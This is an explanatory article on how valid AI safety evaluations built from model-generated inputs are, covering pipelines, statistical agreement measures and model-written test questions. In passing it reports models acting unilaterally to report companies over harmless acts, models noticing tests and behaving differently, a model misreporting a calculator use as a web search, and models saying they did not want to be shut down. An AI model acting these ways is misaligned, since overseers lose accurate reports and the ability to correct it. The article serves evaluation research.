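# The validity of AI safety evaluations built from synthetic inputs

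## What is a synthetic safety evaluation, and what would make it valid?

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI system does something its developers or the public would not want, such as giving dangerous advice, leaking private data or deceiving the person it works for. The evaluator gives the system a set of inputs and counts the bad replies. The failure rate is the share of inputs that get a bad reply. A benchmark is a fixed set of inputs published with a scoring rule so that others can run the same test.

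Some inputs to a safety evaluation are natural, meaning that a person or a working system produced them for a purpose other than testing. An example is a question that somebody typed into a chatbot because they wanted the answer. Researchers write other inputs by hand. Many are now synthetic stimuli, which a model generates as text, speech, images, simulated user messages or simulated tool replies. Evaluators usually want to know how a system will treat real people, and a synthetic test is valid to the extent that it helps them find out.

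### From a risk category to a score

Suppose a company wants to know whether its assistant gives careless medical advice. An evaluator asks a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write medical questions that a user might send. One of them, which no real user wrote, reads: "My hay fever is awful today. Can I take double my usual tablets?"

Large pipelines add more steps before the writing, because a model given only a broad category tends to produce questions that lack variety. *NodeSyn* (Rashid, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such pipeline from Google. A specially trained model splits the category into three levels of increasingly specific topics. Another model searches for published documents on each topic and extracts the countries and social groups they mention. A template then combines topic, group and intended use into a request for a test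 question. Other pipelines filter the items after writing them. For *AgentAtlas* (2026), a test set for AI agents, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote all 1,342 items and their correct answers. A smaller model helped remove faulty items, and a filter removed any that shared too much wording with an earlier one.

An evaluator can also turn the text request into other formats. A speech synthesiser can read the hay fever question aloud in a chosen voice or accent, and an image generator can supply a picture of two tablets in an open palm. An automated auditor, a language model that simulates users and tools to probe another model, can turn the question into a conversation in which the user mentions being about to drive, then complains that the assistant is fussing. If the assistant tries to look up the drug's label, the auditor makes one up. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025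 and later handed to the nonprofit Meridian Labs, automates such conversations and uses a separate judge model to score the transcripts.

The last step is grading, usually by another language model with written criteria. These criteria matter as much as the questions. In NodeSyn's medical test, a reply fails only if it has no disclaimer, so an assistant that says it is not a doctor and then recommends a double dose would pass. Graders also make mistakes. Human reviewers checked 700 of NodeSyn's question, reply and rating sets and found errors in 60 (8.6%). An error rate of that size matters little when the assistant fails on half the questions, but if the true failure rate is 1%, grading errors could outnumber the real failures.

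### Why evaluators use synthetic inputs

Saving labour is an obvious reason to use synthetic inputs. Writing varied test questions by hand is slow, and Anthropic says its auditing tool Petri can cut the hands-on work of testing a new hypothesis about a model to minutes. Automated grading is also cheap. For *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026), a benchmark of 2,013 everyday situations, grading cost $3 with one model and 20 cents with a smaller one.

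Privacy is a harder constraint because spending more does not remove it. Real conversations contain names and details of illnesses and quarrels. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study conducted at OpenAI, used ChatGPT conversations only from users who allowed their data to improve the models. It excluded temporary chats and enterprise accounts, removed identifying details and published only aggregate figures. Researchers outside the company cannot see such logs. One public substitute is WildChat, a set of about one million real chatbot conversations that Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to people who agreed to share their chats. Synthetic messages need no user's consent because no user wrote them.

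Some situations are too rare to find reliably by sampling real conversations. If one conversation in 100,000 contains the situation an evaluator wants to test, a random sample of 10,000 will most likely contain none. Other situations would be illegal to test with real inputs. For example, an evaluator cannot lawfully give an assistant access to a stolen bank account to test whether it would help a thief empty the account.

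Synthetic material also lets an evaluator change one detail of a scenario at a time, which is not possible with real corporate scandals. Anthropic's researchers used Petri to place models as agents inside fictional companies, with evidence of wrongdoing hidden among the files, and watched whether the models tried to report it. When they varied the story, the rate of reporting depended consistently on how freely the instructions let the model act, whether the company's leaders were complicit and how serious the wrongdoing was.

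Finally, test items go out of date. Once a benchmark is public, later models may be trained on its questions. Meanings also shift; the vocabulary and targets of hate speech, for instance, change over time. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Between Rigor and Reality* that the field has no settled practice for retiring or revising old benchmarks. A generator can at least write new items on demand.

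How much safety testing relies on synthetic inputs depends on what one counts. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) catalogued 144 open text datasets for language-model safety. Of the 102 that appeared from 2023 onwards, 21 were written entirely by language models. An informal 2024 estimate found that 45% of the benchmarks in the same catalogue had at least some model-written items. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) looked at 445 language-model benchmarks of all kinds, in a sample ending in 2024, and found that 31.2% used model-generated items. Later papers suggest that the practice has spread, but they give impressions rather than counts. For example, *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026) describes safety datasets as usually generated by language models. WildGuard, a large and widely used collection of safe and unsafe prompts, is 87% synthetic according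 to *GSPR* (2025).

Safety testing has rarely involved real users, so synthetic stimuli did not displace them. About half of the 144 datasets in the SafetyPrompts catalogue were hand-written, mostly by the researchers who published them, and very few contained natural exchanges between people and chatbots. A researcher's guess at what a worried patient might type is not a natural input either. So even a close match between model-written and researcher-written prompts does not show that either resembles real use.

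### What validity means here

Construct validity, in the definition Bean and colleagues use, is the degree to which a test score is evidence for claims about the thing the test is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers have long had to measure things they can't observe directly, such as personality. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces it to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. The construct validity of a synthetic safety test depends on what the test covers, what drives its score, and what the score predicts.

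Coverage, or content validity, means that the test items take in all the important parts of the behaviour. A set of medical questions that contains only healthy adults with colds leaves out children's doses, pregnancy and dangerous combinations of drugs. A production line that starts from a list of categories cannot cover what is missing from the list. This weakness is common. In January 2026 Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks of every origin, synthetic or not, and found that 81% tested only risks that their makers had defined in advance. 68% used isolated single exchanges, so a failure that appears after ten minutes of coaxing would escape them. (The reviewers coded the benchmarks by hand and treat the exact counts as indicative.)

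A test can cover the relevant content and still measure something other than the intended behaviour. Psychologists check for this by testing whether scores agree with other tests of the same behaviour (convergent validity) and do not simply track tests of a different one (discriminant validity). Artifacts are a particular danger with synthetic stimuli. An artifact is a regular feature of the material that is unrelated to the behaviour under test but that a system can respond to. If the synthetic voice garbles the name of the hay fever drug, the assistant may answer a question about another drug, and the evaluator will record a lack of caution when the assistant had misheard the name. Repeating the test does not expose the problem. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that a benchmark can return the same score every time while missing much of what it should measure.

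Most readers of a safety score assume that it predicts later behaviour, a property called predictive validity. Ecological validity means that the test resembles the setting of use. Evidence for either is thin. Only 31.2% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with a comparison to a more realistic setting, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks, and those working in industry said that for their own decisions they relied on attempts to break the system, user logs and user feedback, not on published benchmarks. Five interviews cannot establish what an industry does, but the account is telling because it comes from people who build benchmarks. A score may also fail to predict later behaviour because the model recognises the test and behaves differently.

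### Finding a failure, ranking systems, estimating a rate

How much validity a test needs depends on how the evaluator will use its score, and much confusion comes from using a score for one purpose when the evidence supports only another.

The least demanding purpose of a synthetic evaluation is to find out whether a failure can happen at all, and one clear case is enough for that. In the whistleblowing tests, some models tried to report companies whose supposed offence was plainly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the sea. Even if no such company exists, the transcript shows that a model will act on a story because it resembles wrongdoing, without weighing the harm. Anthropic therefore treats individual findings of this kind as informative regardless of the summary scores. The evaluator still has to check that the grader read the transcript correctly and that the scenario bears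 some relation to situations the system could meet. If 1,000 synthetic prompts turn up nothing, the failure may still occur on a kind of request that the generator never wrote.

A test meant to find failures is better the more of them it provokes, so developers tune it to provoke more. NodeSyn judges its questions by how often models fail on them, and reports failure rates up to five times those on human-written sets. Questions tuned this way are useful for finding failures, but the resulting failure rate doesn't indicate how often models fail in ordinary use.

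Ranking systems by safety is more demanding, but it does not require accurate failure rates. If synthetic prompts double every system's failure rate, the safest system still comes first. The ranking becomes unreliable when the prompts affect systems unequally, for example because one system has learned to spot artificial prompts. Anthropic had this problem in Petri's pilot run of 111 scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored slightly better than GPT-5 on overall misaligned behaviour, but it tended to speculate about being tested, which made exact comparisons difficult.

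The two scores must also measure the same thing. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical trial that compares a new treatment's two-year survival rate with the old treatment's three-year rate, which would not show that the new treatment is better. Researchers who attack AI systems to test their defences do something similar when they compare success rates that rest on different rules for counting a success. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, 2026) surveyed 40 benchmarks and found that choosing a different one can lead to a contradictory conclusion about safety.

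Estimating how often a failure will occur in use is the hardest of the three, because the rate itself has to be accurate. The test inputs must appear in roughly the same proportions as in real use, and most test sets deliberately depart from those proportions. Williams and colleagues, whose own method starts from real conversations, argue that suites of synthetic, hand-written or deliberately difficult prompts remain necessary for stress-testing but give limited evidence about frequency. In the review of 210 benchmarks, 79% relied mainly or wholly on the proportion of passes and fails, and Yu and colleagues object that benchmark makers often present such proportions as if they were the probability of harm.

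They illustrate the difference with a simple correction, multiplying the failure rate in each category by that category's share of real requests. On the AIR 2024 benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from March 2024, failed to refuse 19.4% of requests for sexual content and 15.2% of requests involving violence or extremism. These rates are similar, but sexual content accounted for 5.9% of the WildChat data and violence or extremism for 0.8%. The expected failures are therefore about 115 and 12 per 10,000 requests, about a tenfold difference.

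Even the corrected figures are rough. WildChat's users had sought out a free, anonymous chatbot, and the users of another product may ask for different things. The multiplication corrects only the mix of categories. It still assumes that within each category the model fails as often on real requests as on the benchmark's, which nobody can know without testing the model on both.

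## How is agreement between synthetic and real results measured?

A short formula separates the error that Yu and colleagues' reweighting corrects from the error that it leaves in place.

### Mix shift and style shift

Suppose an evaluator sorts requests into kinds. For each kind k, let pₖ be its share of real traffic and rₖ the system's failure rate on real requests of that kind. Let qₖ and sₖ be the share and the failure rate in the synthetic set. The overall real rate R and the overall synthetic rate S are then weighted sums:

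R = Σ pₖ rₖ

S = Σ qₖ sₖ

Subtracting one from the other and regrouping gives

R − S = Σ (pₖ − qₖ) sₖ + Σ pₖ (rₖ − sₖ)

The sum containing (pₖ − qₖ) is the mix shift, the part of the gap that arises because kinds of input occur in different proportions. The sum containing (rₖ − sₖ) is the style shift, the part that arises because the system responds differently to the same kind of input when it is synthetic. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) uses the same formula to explain why a prediction model does worse in a new setting, and calls the two sums covariate shift and outcome shift.

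Take an assistant that should not help people spy on their partners. Some users ask for this outright. Others ask indirectly, for instance by describing the partner's phone as their own. Suppose the generator wrote mostly overt requests:

| Kind of request | Share of synthetic set | Share of real traffic | Failure rate, synthetic | Failure rate, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt | 90% | 30% | 1% | 1% |
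| Indirect | 10% | 70% | 15% | 20% |

The synthetic test gives a failure rate of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 15% = 2.4%. Keeping the synthetic failure rates but using the proportions of real traffic gives 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 15% = 10.8%. The true rate is 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 20% = 14.3%. The synthetic test therefore underestimates the true rate by 11.9 percentage points, of which 8.4 come from the difference in mix and 3.5 from the difference in style.

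Reweighting removes the 8.4 points. To do it, the evaluator needs an estimate of how common each kind of request is but does not have to run the system again. Reweighting does not remove the 3.5 points, because no weighting of synthetic indirect requests can show how the system handles real ones.

The split depends on the order of the steps and on the list of kinds. If the evaluator had put in the real failure rates first and then changed the proportions, style would account for 0.5 points and mix for 11.4. The order used here is practical because the mix shift equals what reweighting would repair. The list of kinds also affects how much can be repaired. Perhaps real indirect requests fail more often because many of them come late in long conversations. If the synthetic set contains a few long conversations, counting them as a separate kind will turn some of the style shift into mix shift,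 which reweighting can repair.

Reweighting cannot correct for kinds of request that the synthetic set lacks altogether. If 5% of real requests came in a language the generator never used, and the assistant failed on 40% of them, they would add two failures to every 100 requests. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) gives such inputs a separate term in its breakdown of the change in performance. In its example, a model that predicts whether people have jobs is 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% accurate in Maryland. The paper compares the two states directly only for people whose demographics are common in both. For people rarely seen in West Virginia, it proposes collecting new data.

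Cai and colleagues find this common ground by training a classifier to tell the two sources apart and giving most weight to the examples it cannot confidently assign to either. With synthetic text, the classifier may recognise every generated prompt, which leaves no common ground in the wording. The evaluator then has to compare coarser features such as topic or length.

### Four levels of agreement

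The gap between one system's scores on two tests is one measure of how well the tests agree. In *Synthetic Twins*, Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues (2026) ran speech recognisers on real recordings and on synthetic copies of them, and measured agreement at four levels. They set a pass threshold for each level before computing any results, so they could not pick a standard that their data already met.

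| Level | What the evaluator computes | Threshold for a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Kendall's τ between the systems' real and synthetic error rates | τ of at least 0.80, with at least 90% of significantly different pairs in the same order |
| Absolute rate | Signed gap for each system, Δ = S − R | No more than 2 points either way, for at least 80% of systems |
| Item difficulty | Spearman's ρ between real and synthetic errors over paired items, and the false-alarm rate | ρ of at least 0.60, with at most 20% false alarms |
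| Calibration | Regression R ≈ a + bS, tested on a system left out of the fit | Average error of at most 3 points |

Kendall's τ counts pairs of systems. If C pairs come in the same order on both tests and D pairs in opposite orders, and there are no ties, then

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

A value of 1 means identical orders and −1 means reversed ones. The threshold of 0.80 corresponds to 90% of pairs in the right order. Spearman's ρ uses ranks instead. With n systems, no ties, and d for the difference between a system's two ranks,

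ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Because it squares the differences, Spearman's measure penalises one system that moves five places more than five systems that each move one.

Neither measure takes any account of the size of the rates. Here are three invented systems:

| System | Synthetic failure rate | Real failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 2% |
| B | 0.2% | 4% |
| C | 0.4% | 8% |

The correlation coefficients τ and ρ can both equal 1 even when every synthetic rate is too low by a factor of twenty. Medical researchers met this problem decades ago when comparing new measuring instruments with established ones. *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* (*Lancet*, 1986) warned that correlation is a misleading measure of agreement. A thermometer that always reads five degrees too high correlates perfectly with an accurate one.

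The signed gap reveals such errors. Evaluators should report it separately for each system, because a gap of +5 points for one and −5 for another averages to zero.

Two tests can produce the same failure rate on quite different inputs, so agreement on item difficulty requires more than matching totals. Measuring it requires twins, which are synthetic stimuli that each match one particular natural input. The correlation between item difficulty in the two versions then shows whether the system has trouble with the same items. In practice this correlation can't reach 1, because testing only a few systems gives a noisy measure of an item's difficulty. In the speech experiment, this noise limited the observable correlation to about 0.80, so a threshold of 0.60 is stricter than it looks.

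Tuncer and colleagues define the false-alarm rate as the share of all system-item pairs in which an error occurs only on the synthetic version. This works for speech recognition, where errors are common, but in a safety test it can greatly understate the problem. If an assistant fails on 10 of 1,000 synthetic inputs and on none of the matching natural inputs, the false-alarm rate is only 1%, even though every failure was a false alarm. When failures are rare, it makes more sense to divide the number of false alarms by the number of failures on the synthetic inputs.

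Calibration accepts that synthetic rates may be wrong and asks whether they are wrong in a predictable way. In the invented table, multiplying by twenty would repair all three. The evaluator fits a line to the systems with known real rates and uses it to predict the rate of a system left out of the fit. Williams and colleagues did a version of this with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real requests chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. For each type of misbehaviour they fitted

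log(real rate) = α log(test rate) + β

to three earlier models and applied the result to GPT-5.4. A line with two adjustable numbers and three data points has little left over to check it with. And no line helps when the test score never moves. For extremist content the challenging prompts produced no failures in any of the models, while the real rate rose about eighteenfold between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

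A synthetic test may agree with real results only for the systems used to build it, so agreement should also be checked on systems that were left out. In *EvalBuilder* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents wrote cheap substitutes for two expensive coding benchmarks. The agents could see the real scores of seven models but not of three others. One substitute correctly ordered 70% of pairs among the seven models whose scores the agents could see. For pairs that included at least one of the other three, it correctly ordered 14%, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

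### Multiplicative error and worth

A tolerance of 2 points suits speech recognition, but a safety failure may occur once in 10,000 conversations, and a test that reported zero would pass easily. For rare failures the ratio between the rates is more informative than the difference. Multiplicative error, the measure that Williams and colleagues use, is the larger rate divided by the smaller:

multiplicative error = max(R/S, S/R)

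A multiplicative error of 2 means the estimate is too high or too low by a factor of two. In the spying example, the synthetic test is wrong by a factor of 6, and reweighting reduces this to 1.3. One of OpenAI's own forecasts shows why the ratio matters. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply in past conversations before its release. They predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, the model would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The rate after release was 35.2 per 100,000. The difference is only 0.03 percentage points, but the multiplicative error is 21.

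The ratio doesn't work when either count is zero. Williams and colleagues avoid this by estimating the failure rate for K failures in N trials as (K + ½)/(N + 1), so zero failures in 1,000 trials gives a rate of about 0.05%. The ½ is a convention, and with small samples it can strongly affect the result.

Neither measure tells an evaluator how much real data the synthetic set could replace. For that, Tuncer and colleagues propose a set's worth, the number of randomly drawn natural inputs that would estimate the real rate as accurately as the whole synthetic set does. If R̂(n) is the failure rate on n random natural inputs, the worth is the n at which

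E|R̂(n) − R| = |S − R|

The left side is the average error of a random sample, which shrinks as the sample grows. The right side is the error of the synthetic set. In the spying example, the synthetic set has an error of 11.9 points, which about six random real requests would match on average. After reweighting, the error falls to 3.5 points, which corresponds to about 64 requests. Generating more synthetic prompts in the same way would not increase these numbers, because the calculation does not depend on the size of the synthetic set.

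Survey statisticians know the danger of large biased samples well, which Xiao-Li Meng summarized as "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) describes an effective sample size based on squared error, which Meng introduced in 2018 and which is closely related to worth.

*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) examines language models that stand in for people answering a survey. In its illustration, 40% of real people give a certain answer, but the model's simulated people give it 60% of the time. With a handful of simulated answers, the margin of error is wide enough to include the true share. From about 18 answers onwards, it is too narrow. Huang and colleagues therefore use questions with known human answers to find the largest number of simulated responses whose margin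 of error still usually includes the human result.

A very small sample of real people can be closer to a population's answer than synthetic data is. *Synthetic social data* (2025) compared answers from six language models with the World Values Survey, a large international opinion survey. The average of two randomly drawn people was closer to the population's answer than the synthetic average in 60.8% of cases, and with 16 people the figure was over 86%.

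Worth can be misleading when failures are rare. Suppose the real failure rate is 0.1% and a synthetic set produces no failures, so its error is 0.1 percentage points. A random sample of about 690 natural inputs has the same average error, since about half of such samples would also contain no failures. The synthetic set is therefore worth about 690 natural inputs by definition, even though it detected no failures. For rare failures, an evaluator should report multiplicative error as well as worth.

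### Which level each purpose needs

For an evaluator who only wants to find failures, the useful measure is the share of discovered failures that are false alarms, meaning they occur on synthetic inputs but not on similar natural ones. Such an evaluator can ignore rankings and overall rates.

To identify the safer of several systems, synthetic questions must rank them in the same order as real ones, and they may do so for one kind of comparison but not another. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) found this in tests of systems that look up documents before answering. Synthetic and human questions mostly gave the same ranking of retrieval settings, but not of the language models that wrote the answers. One suspected reason is that GPT-4o wrote the synthetic questions and may have had an advantage in answering ones in its own style.

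To estimate a rate, the evaluator needs synthetic results that match the real rate itself, or a calibration that has worked on systems it was not fitted to. Accurate rates do not guarantee a correct ranking, because small errors can reorder systems whose rates are close together. In Zhu and colleagues' study, the substitute benchmark with the smallest average error, 3 points, put only 43% of pairs in the right order.

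### Why a high correlation can prove little

Three systems can be ranked in only six orders, so a test with no validity would match the real order one time in six. With four systems, the chance is one in 24. Even with six systems, swapping two adjacent ones in the ranking changes Kendall's τ by 0.13.

Results on real benchmarks are just as unstable. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 40 language-model benchmarks and found that the rank correlation τ between the same two could range from about 0.65 to 0.99, depending on the models included. It recommends comparing benchmarks on at least ten randomly chosen models. In machine translation, *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) found that two automatic scores correlated perfectly with human judgement for the systems ranked second to fifth, but had a correlation of −1 for the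 top four.

Adding more systems doesn't help much if some are obviously bad. Almost any test can tell a terrible system from a good one, and each such easy pair raises the correlation. Mathur and colleagues found that one automatic score correlated with human ratings at 0.92 across 22 English–German translation systems, but at −0.01 without the two outliers. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) found something similar for ROUGE, a standard score for automatic summaries. For pairs of systems less than half a ROUGE point apart, its agreement with human judges was close to zero, and new papers typically reported improvements of about that size. Likewise, a correlation inflated by an old model that fails half the time is little help to a company choosing between two careful assistants.

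Evaluators can check for this by computing agreement separately among close competitors, as Perlitz and colleagues advise, and by recomputing it without influential cases. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tests whether AI can predict the effects of changes at a company. Its ranking of 12 models agreed with their ranking on real changes at ρ = 0.92, and randomly shuffling the scores almost never produced a match that close. But leaving out two changes at US banks lowered ρ to 0.73. One model fell from second to fifth because scores in the middle of the field were so close. More test items can separate such systems, but *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for models that work with tables, includes a proof that with large test sets the closest pair determines how fast two benchmarks converge on the same ranking.

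The same inflation occurs when the correlation is calculated across types of failure instead of systems. Williams and colleagues' forecasts correlated with the real rates at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 combinations of misbehaviour and model release, including the one with the 21-fold error. The real rates ranged from about one to more than 100 per 100,000 replies, so much of that correlation could come simply from distinguishing common failures from rare ones.

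## Do model-written prompts measure the same thing as prompts people write?

In December 2022 Anthropic released 154 sets of test questions that language models had written with little human help. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2023) describes the method, in which one model writes the questions and another filters them.

### Anthropic's model-written questions

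For most of the sets, the researchers asked a model to write first-person statements that a person with some trait, such as agreeableness or a wish for power, would agree with and others would not. They then swapped "agree" and "disagree" in the request to get statements that such a person would reject. The model wrote 5,000 statements of each kind. A second model estimated how likely each statement was to have the right label, and the researchers kept the statements with the most certain labels, up to 500 of each kind. The finished test asks an assistant whether it would say each statement and counts how often the answers match the trait.

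Sixteen of the sets use multiple-choice questions to cover worries about advanced AI, such as a desire for power or survival. The researchers wrote ten examples for each topic, showed the generator five at a time in random order, and kept the best 1,000 of its questions.

Crowdworkers then checked samples from the sets and agreed with 90 to 100% of the labels. For the sixteen advanced-AI sets, Perez and colleagues also had crowdworkers write questions from similar instructions. Reviewers judged the label correct on 93% of the model-written questions and 97% of the human-written ones, and rated their relevance at 4.13 and 4.39 out of 5, respectively.

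These checks show that the answer key is mostly right and the questions are on topic, but a question can pass both and still be a poor test. When the researchers asked for statements that someone who shares the philosopher Derek Parfit's beliefs would reject, the generator produced lines such as "I support slavery." The label is correct, but nearly everyone else would reject the statement too, so it doesn't test for Parfit's views in particular. The filter made this worse by favoring statements with the most certain labels, which tend to be the most typical ones. Crowdworkers noticed that most items tested strong versions of a trait.

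The method worked best where the format left the generator little freedom. Winogender is a hand-made set of 60 sentences with a missing pronoun, which researchers use to test whether a model assumes that a nurse is a woman or a dentist is a man. Perez and colleagues spent 40 hours building a series of generation and filtering steps that produced about 3,000 such sentences. For all but the smallest model, the generated set gave an estimate of gender bias within the original set's margin of error, and its own margin was narrower. But a sentence that must contain an occupation, a second person and a blank pronoun leaves far less room for differences in topic or tone than a request for dangerous advice does.

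Perez and colleagues mostly used their questions to compare models. They found, for example, that larger models more often repeated a user's opinions back, and that training on human feedback made a model more likely to say it did not want to be shut down. Such comparisons can still be valid when the questions contain an error, if the error affects all the models equally.

### The same trait, two different scores

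*Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking* (Dev et al., 2024) re-examines the sixteen multiple-choice sets, which contain about 24,500 questions, roughly a third of them written by humans. If the human and model questions measured the same trait equally well, a model should score about the same on both. On average, GPT-3.5's scores differed by 14 percentage points and Claude 3 Haiku's by 23. In the most extreme case, Haiku chose the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones. Because the gap was larger for one model than for the other, comparisons between models are also in doubt.

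The 63-point gap may be inflated by an error in the answer key. Dev and colleagues report that the key for power-seeking was entirely inverted, but they do not say whether they corrected it before calculating the two figures. If they did not, correcting it would turn 88% into 12% and shrink the gap to 13 points. The averages would be less affected, because they cover all sixteen categories and the post reports inverted keys in only two.

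The questions also differed as text. Dev and colleagues converted each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and trained a simple linear classifier to separate the human-written questions from the model-written ones. It classified 99% of them correctly, although the researchers had trouble telling the groups apart when they read random samples. Some of the differences were trivial. All of the human-written questions and none of the model-written ones ended with "Answer:". Some of the model-written questions contained stray code, appeared ten or more times, or had the intended choice marked "(PICK THIS)". Any of these artifacts can affect a model's answers for reasons unrelated to power.

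To test whether the gap was inevitable, Dev and colleagues generated the questions again with a 2024 model, using the original definitions and examples. They also extracted the main topics of the human-written questions and prompted the model to write about those. The gap in scores fell to 2 or 3 points, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 70%. The gap closed this far only once the topics matched, so a good part of it probably arose because the human-written and model-written questions had covered different topics. But the generator had also improved, and the experiment cannot separate the two causes.

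When the human-written questions and the older generator's give different results for a trait, at least one set measures it wrongly, but the difference alone cannot show which. To test whether the human-written questions were better, Dev and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o mini, grade every question from 1 to 10 against written criteria. The model-written questions averaged 8.1, the examples by Anthropic's researchers 7.5 and the other human-written questions 7.2. A model may give higher grades to prose written by other models, and this one gave its highest average to the set with "(PICK THIS)" in it, so the grades are weak evidence that the model-written questions were better. They are still a reason not to treat the human-written questions as a standard. People who write hundreds of questions to order get bored, repeat themselves and make mistakes, and nobody had asked a chatbot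 these questions because they wanted an answer.

### Valid questions that are easier to answer

Reading tests allow a cleaner comparison because the questions have right answers. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to recreate parts of two respected tests, CondaQA and DROP. CondaQA tests whether a reader understands what a negation in a passage implies, and DROP requires arithmetic or comparison with the numbers in a passage.

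The original crowdworkers' instructions worked badly as prompts, so the researchers wrote new ones in several rounds. They had the model propose several questions for each passage and used more model calls to discard the unsuitable ones. One of the researchers then checked more than 200 of the results and judged that 73% of the CondaQA questions and 89% of the DROP questions followed the original guidelines. Sixteen language-technology researchers also compared generated and human-written items, shown in random order, and judged which followed the guidelines better. They favoured the generated items in five of six comparisons, sometimes narrowly.

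By the usual checks, then, the generated tests were good. But models found them easier. These are the shares of CondaQA questions that five models answered correctly:

| Model | Human-written questions | Generated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0% | 81.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7% | 79.7% |
| o3-mini | 72.4% | 83.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 84.1% |

The average rises by about 7 points, and GPT-4o moves from last place to first. Kendall's τ between the two columns is −0.2, which means that more pairs of models swap places than keep their order. Chance alone could explain the new order, because the generated test had only 59 questions. Each question is worth 1.7 points, and about five answers separate the best model from the worst.

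On DROP the gap seemed much larger. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on the human-written questions and 84.8 on the generated ones. Gill and colleagues thought the first score was suspiciously low, so they ran the model on 1,000 questions from the original test, and it scored 83.1. The small human-written sample contained only questions for which earlier researchers had also written altered versions, and these happened to be unusually hard. With the larger sample, the gap falls from 23 points to less than 2. Most of the evidence that generated questions are easier therefore comes from CondaQA, where scores on the small and large human-written samples were similar.

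Gill and colleagues suspect that the human-written questions are harder because their writers were more inventive and followed the guidelines less strictly. The human-written CondaQA questions averaged 27 words and the generated ones 18. Selection may also have contributed by removing difficult generated questions. The researchers kept a generated question only if at least two of three paid annotators gave the same answer, and people are more likely to disagree on difficult questions.

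If generated questions are too easy, a safety test will understate how often the assistant fails. But generated material can also be hard. In *Beyond Static Benchmarks*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) had language models write harmful posts as invented people, each with a demographic identity, interests and a strategy for causing harm. These posts were harder for several detection systems to catch than those in existing benchmarks. Google's NodeSyn pipeline also produced more failures than human-written sets. The difficulty of a generated test depends on what its makers asked for and which items they kept, so it doesn't show how difficult real use is.

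### When the test's author is also a candidate

OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo wrote the generated CondaQA questions, and the three OpenAI models in the table gained an average of 9 points on them, while the other two models gained an average of 3. This pattern did not appear on DROP. Other researchers have since tested directly whether a model has an advantage on questions it wrote.

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, studied translation into English from languages with little online text, such as Bemba and Aymara. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language, and all three models translated them. When a model both wrote the texts and graded the translations, its own translations ranked first in the average across four languages. This was true of all three models. The researchers then isolated the effect of the writing by using an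 independent scoring program as the grader. Each model ranked between 0.09 and 0.24 places higher on its own texts than on the other models' texts. When the model that wrote the texts also graded the translations, this advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places.

Repetition explains some of this. Each model's texts resembled one another more than other models' texts, even when the topics differed, and 22% of Gemini's texts kept repeating the same short phrases. A model also translated its own garbled text better than its competitors did. Xu and colleagues say that these quirks are minimal in languages with plenty of training text. If so, they should affect an English safety test less than a multilingual one.

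Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, looked for the same bias in mathematics and language understanding. Each of seven models wrote its own benchmark. Compared with their results on human-made benchmarks, models did better on their own tests by an average of about 10% of the typical score in mathematics and 6% in language understanding. The researchers then split the advantage into three parts by changing the questions' wording, their subject matter and the answer key separately:

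| Source of the advantage | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the key | 67% | 80% |
| Choice of subject matter | 18% | 11% |
| Style of wording | 15% | 9% |

Most of the advantage a model had on a test it wrote itself came from errors in the answer key. A model that gets a sum wrong while writing the key tends to repeat the mistake when it takes the test, and the wrong answer is marked correct. Style mattered least, although it seems like the most obvious worry.

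Neither study used safety prompts. Most refusal tests have no answer key, but the grader plays a similar role by deciding which replies count as failures. If the results carry over to these tests, an evaluator would gain more by choosing a grader from a different model family than by choosing a different writer. Translation and mathematics tests can't show whether a model is more likely to refuse harmful requests that it wrote itself.

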